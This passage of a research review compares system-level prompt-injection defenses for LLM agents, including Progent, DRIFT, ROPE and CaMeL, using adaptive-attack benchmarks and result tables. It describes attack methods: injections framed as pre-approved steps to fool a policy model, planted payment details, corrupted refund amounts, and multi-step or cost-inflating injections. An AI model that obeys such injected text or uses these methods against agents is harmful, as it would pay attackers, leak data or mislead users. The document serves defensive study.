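Delegation raises the same problem as compaction. In Claude Code, a parent agent can assign part of its work to a sub-agent, which receives the parent's instructions as a user message. Fei and colleagues found this in all 78 sub-agent transcripts they examined. If the parent has read a supplier's email and tells the sub-agent to pay the account listed there, the sub-agent's program receives this as a request from its user. Any restriction on the parent's context is lost unless the label is passed on with the instruction. The same problem occurs when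 the sub-agent reports back, because its report may contain text from web pages that the parent never opened.

Fei and colleagues argue that their proof also covers handoffs between agents, but they haven't measured how often attacks through these handoffs succeed. When different companies run the agents, the receiving company would also need a reason to trust the labels. Records that reveal tampering could help, but Wang and colleagues found little reporting of them in a review of 71 works on agent traces and provenance. None of the benchmarks in that review tests the complete chain of provenance through an agent's work.

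## Adaptive attacks on defenses enforced outside the model

Adaptive attacks defeated spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and Meta SecAlign by finding words that the model would follow. A program that checks tool calls makes the attacker's job harder, because the injection has to get the model to request a harmful call and that call then has to pass the check. Rewording the injected text doesn't help a call pass unless the check depends on what the text says. This is a good reason to expect system-level defenses to hold up better, but few researchers have tested whether they do. Ma and colleagues note that Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks broke most of the twelve defenses they tried, tested no system-level defenses.

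### Three ways to check a tool call

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE all intercept tool calls, but they differ in how much they rely on a language model that reads untrusted text.

In Progent, a language model writes rules from the user's request, and ordinary code enforces them. The rules cover tools and their arguments but don't track where an argument came from, so a rule that allows payments to any account also allows payments to the attacker's account. The model can also revise the rules in response to what the tools return, so an attacker can try to get it to loosen them.

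DRIFT's plan lists the tool calls and arguments that the user's request is expected to need. When the agent departs from the plan, a language model judges whether the new call fits the request. Another model-based component removes any instructions in tool results that conflict with the request.

ROPE dates from August 2026. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, describe a program that checks the origin of each sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment. A rule for each argument specifies which of these sources may supply it:

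- the user's own request
- content from a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, such as an email from a particular colleague
- protected fields in the user's own records, such as a log of past payments

Let A be the set of sources that the rule accepts, and let C_t(a) be the texts from source a that are available by step t. ROPE allows the value v only if

$$
v \text{ occurs whole in some } c \in \bigcup_{a \in A} C_t(a)
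$$

"Whole" means that ann@firm.com doesn't count as occurring in joann@firm.com. In the Project X errand, the outsider's address appears only in the outsider's own email, so ROPE would block a message to that address regardless of the email's contents. A language model adapts the rules to each request, but it reads only trusted information, so an injection can't reach it. Some arguments, such as the body of a message, may come from any source.

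### AutoDojo

Ma and colleagues released the AutoDojo benchmark in June 2026 and later extended it to cover ROPE. AutoDojo tests ten defenses, mainly on five models, against an attacker who revises injections.

AutoDojo searches for a single injection that works for many different requests, because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. An injection's score is the number of requests for which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and this score is the only feedback the attacker gets. In each of six rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro uses the highest-scoring attempts to guess what kind of defense is active and write a new injection. AutoDojo then returns the highest-scoring new injection.

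These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, on 389 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel suites:

| Defense | Tasks completed without attack | Static attack success | AutoDojo attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
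| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |

AutoDojo did worse than the static attack on the undefended agent, partly because Ma and colleagues required it to return a new injection even where an old one worked better. A real attacker could use either injection, so the higher of the two figures is the better guide to the risk. Progent's fall of half a percentage point is only two cases, and Ma and colleagues give no margins of error, so it isn't evidence of a real difference.

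DRIFT was the only system-level defense in the table that AutoDojo clearly weakened. The attack success rate also more than doubled on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 3.9% to 9.0%, and rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the ROPE study, Ma and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended, and the success rate against DRIFT on Qwen3-235B rose from 7.1% to 28.5%. DRIFT relies on models that read the attacker's text, so better wording can fool them as well as the agent. DRIFT's effect on task completion also varied by model. It lowered the completion rate by about 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while the Gemini agent completed slightly more tasks with DRIFT.

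Progent does well in the table because AgentDojo's tasks are fairly predictable. On AgentDyn, it reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 6.7%, and AutoDojo still succeeded 12.7% of the time. The results may also overstate how well both Progent and DRIFT resist attacks. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the injections with an open model doing the planning and policy writing, then measured success with GPT-4o in that role. An attacker who developed injections against the final configuration would probably do better.

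CaMeL allowed at most 1.8% of attacks to succeed on any of the five models, and revising the injections made almost no difference. It also reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defense on four of the five. Some of its security may come from the agent doing very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attacks that CaMeL had blocked while leaving the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the agent stopped after at most two tool calls.

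ROPE best balances task completion and security in these tests. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of tasks with ROPE, slightly fewer than without it, and AutoDojo succeeded 2.9% of the time. The ROPE study proves that rewording untrusted text can't change the program's decision about a given value, as long as the platform's records of who wrote what are correct. An attacker can still change which calls the agent attempts. Xinhang Ma is the first author of both studies, so an attack by an outside team would be a more convincing test of ROPE.

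Ma and colleagues also examined all 51 static attacks that succeeded against ROPE across their tests. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply, which ROPE doesn't check (for example, a recommendation for the attacker's hotel). In another 21, the agent sent a phishing link or other unwanted content to a recipient that ROPE rightly accepted. The remaining seven involved a sensitive value that the user had left for an untrusted document to supply.

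### An attack on Progent's policy model

Progent's clearest weak point is the model that revises its rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that builds agent-security tools, attacked this model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They wrote an injection that presented the attacker's goal as a harmless, already approved step in the user's task, hoping the policy model would add the necessary tool to the permitted list.

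They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and as the policy model. The test covered the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites, with every injection task in the suite, and they ran everything three times. The average attack success rates were:

| Suite | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
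| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attack, but the test is little evidence of how it would do against a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues wrote one template with Progent in mind and didn't revise it when it failed, so the attack is only weakly adaptive. They suspect that the template's gentler wording made the agent less likely to follow the injection, which would lower the success rate even if the policy model was fooled. The Workspace result also lowers every average without testing Progent, because the small model ignored those injections even with no defense.

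The three runs gave very similar results, so the experiment is repeatable, but other tasks or a more capable agent might give different rates. Progent's developers had attacked their own policy model using GPT-4o and, according to Narisetty and colleagues, reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%, so the results from two very different models agree at least somewhat.

Under the standard attack, Progent reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1%. It also required about 15 times as many model calls per task, because it writes a policy at the start and may update it after each tool call.

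### How much the user leaves open

An attack is easier to disguise when the user has asked the agent to take its directions from outside text. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the request leaves open:

- In a fully specified task, the request names the action and all its details, such as changing the user's address to one given in the message.
- In a task with open parameters, the request names the action but the agent has to look up some details. One example is paying a bill whose amount and payee are in a file.
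- In a task with an open action, the agent has to find out what to do. One example is doing everything on a to-do list at a web address.

With no defense on GPT-4o-mini, the static attack succeeded in 43.3% of fully specified cases, 63.9% of those with open parameters and 87.5% of those with an open action. AutoDojo's success rates on the same model were:

| Defense | Fully specified | Parameters open | Action open |
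|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| Spotlighting | 33.1% | 51.7% | 70.8% |
| PIGuard (injection detector) | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

PIGuard looks for text that reads like an instruction to the agent. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, an attacker can put the wrong account number in an ordinary-looking bill, and PIGuard has no instruction to detect. Progent and DRIFT avoid this problem on many tasks where the request leaves the action open, because they base the agent's permissions on the request. If the request says only to read a list, they may permit only tools that read, which blocks the attacker's payment but also any legitimate payment the list calls for.

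The pattern is plausible, but the numbers for open actions come from only four user tasks and 24 attack cases, so 8.3% is two successful attacks. Three of the four tasks are in the Slack suite, where attacks tend to succeed more often anyway, and that suite has no fully specified tasks to compare them with. Banking is the only suite with all three types. There, AutoDojo succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent in 13.9%, 23.2% and 66.7% of cases, in the same order as the table. The pattern disappeared in AgentDyn's suite of daily tasks, where attacks on the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in more than 66% of cases for every type. In that suite, the agent read much the same material whatever the user had asked.

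The categories are also a matter of judgment. AutoDojo counts 17 of AgentDojo's 57 tasks in these suites as fully specified, while the ROPE study counts 25.

### When the user says to follow a document

A provenance check is easy to define when a request names the recipient and the amount, because the program can require both to come from the user. It is much less clear what the program should require when the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says.

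In one of the ROPE study's examples, the user asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions inside. The payee's account number appears only in the bill. ROPE blocks the payment even though there is no attack, because a number inserted by someone who altered the bill would have the same origin as the real one. Of 411 runs without attacks, 215 failed, but ROPE had blocked a call in only 96 of those. In 83 of the 96, as in this example, the correct value came only from text that an attacker could have written.

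Knowing who wrote a piece of text helps more than knowing which document it came from. In another example, a user asks the agent to follow John's emailed instructions for updating a software project. The mail system can confirm that the message came from John's account, so ROPE can accept the values in it, and the agent completed the task. But any outsider's text that John had pasted into the message would also count as his.

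The user may also want a source to decide some things but not others. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack as planted content meant to influence a decision its source has no authority to make. Suppose an agent at an online marketplace has to settle a refund, and its user says that the order record determines the amount. The record authorizes $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. The buyer may describe the damage but may not set the refund, so the claim is an attack even if it contains no instruction. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a false answer would be misinformation, and a record of its origin wouldn't reveal that it was false.

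Their benchmark has 90 such cases, in which the attacker tries to corrupt something the task requires instead of adding a new task. These are averages over five models:

| Defense | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 17.0% |
| Progent | 74.9% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 88.9% | 7.0% |
| CaMeL | 13.3% | 1.3% |

Progent hardly helped, although nobody had adapted the attacks to it. The agent needed the refund tool for its own task, so rules about which tools it could use did not block the call, and rules about arguments seldom caught the wrong amount. Progent blocked only 8 of the 116 corrupted calls in a sample of runs on two models that Zhang and colleagues examined. DRIFT did better, but its component that removes suspicious text gave about the same result on its own (6.6%), so the plan added no measurable protection. DRIFT therefore depends on a model's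 ability to recognize an attack.

CaMeL can require the amount to come from a trusted field, and Zhang and colleagues wrote policies that did so. This requirement makes sense because each request specifies which source determines the amount. A user who asks an agent to do everything in a document gives it no such guidance. The program can still check who was able to edit the document, and it can forbid some actions or cap payments regardless of the document's contents. Within those limits, it can't use origin to distinguish a planted line from a genuine one in the same file. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for such defenses, and say there is no principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure.

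### Stronger attackers

The attacks on Progent, DRIFT, ROPE and CaMeL were much weaker than those that broke the model-level defenses. AutoDojo allows six revisions, while the search by Nasr and colleagues had up to 800 tries per case. Most of the main AutoDojo models are small or old, and Narisetty and colleagues used a very weak one. Neither AutoDojo nor Narisetty and colleagues used a team of expert human attackers or an attacker with access to the model's weights, and no published test of these four defenses appears to have used either.

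It is hard to say how much a stronger attacker would gain. Doubling AutoDojo's budget to 12 rounds raised its success rate against PIGuard only from 28.0% to 30.8%, but Ma and colleagues didn't repeat this test for the system-level defenses. Access to the weights may add little for now. Ma and colleagues report that in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a search that saw only the agent's behavior beat GCG, which uses the weights, on AgentDojo. But one of the older attacks in their own comparison outperformed AutoDojo against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini, so DRIFT's 6.4% is not the most an attacker can achieve. Attackers are also improving. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes groups of agents that share notes while they search for injections, though its findings concern models rather than the programs around them.

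Defenses differ more against attacks that unfold over several steps. The ROPE study used a fixed set of attacks that spread one goal across emails, calendar entries and files. On Qwen3-235B, these attacks succeeded 69.8% of the time with no defense, 25.4% with DRIFT, 15.1% with Progent and never with ROPE.

A tester can also skip the search for good injections and assume that the attacker has already won control of the model. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, did this for agents that use a web browser. Whenever untrusted text had reached a model, the tester chose that model's output, including any tool call. No wording could give an attacker more control than this, so the test measures only what the surrounding program allows. Their system, SPIDES, hides untrusted and private parts of a page behind variables, much as FIDES does, and checks each click or form against labels.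 They compared it with two other browser defenses on 56 attacks and five models:

| Defense | Attack success, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| SOPGuard | 53.2% to 73.2% |
| UCM | 4.6% to 6.8% |
| SPIDES | 0% |

SOPGuard controls only data that moves between websites, so it misses attacks within one site. UCM hides what visitors have written but doesn't stop leaks of private data. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model. Its 0% attack success rate follows from its design if the labels are right. The test used correct labels for every part of every page. On the real web, the operators of trusted sites would have to supply the labels, and SPIDES, like FIDES, treats anything they leave unlabeled as trusted and public.

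Such an attacker would probably do well against Progent and DRIFT, because both let a model that reads untrusted text affect which calls may run. ROPE and CaMeL don't depend on such a model to approve calls, but someone or something still has to choose their policies. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested policies set in advance and policies selected by a language model, both against an attacker who knew the defense. No attack succeeded in any of the four suites when policies were set in advance. When a language model selected the policy, attacks succeeded in about 10% of Banking scenarios and in none of the other three suites.

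A model that adapts a defense's rules can choose them badly even when an attacker can't influence it. ROPE normally uses Claude Opus 4.8 to adapt its rules to each request. When Gemini 3 Flash did this instead, it loosened far more rules, and static attacks on AgentDyn succeeded 5.8% of the time instead of 0.3%. When Ma and colleagues prevented the weaker models from loosening any default rule, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed at most 18.3% of its tasks, half as many as with Opus.

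Information-flow control can also leave gaps when developers adapt it to a new setting. *A2M* (2026) attacked an agent through third-party tools while a defense modeled on FIDES was running. On GLM-4.6, three types of attack still succeeded 20.6%, 22.9% and 11.1% of the time. Another made the agent's work cost nine times as much as usual, down from 32 times without the defense. The test covered one configuration and not FIDES itself, so the results may reflect gaps in the policy more than a fault in the method. The inflated cost is a separate problem, because a policy about where data may go doesn't limit how often an attacker can make the agent repeat permitted calls.
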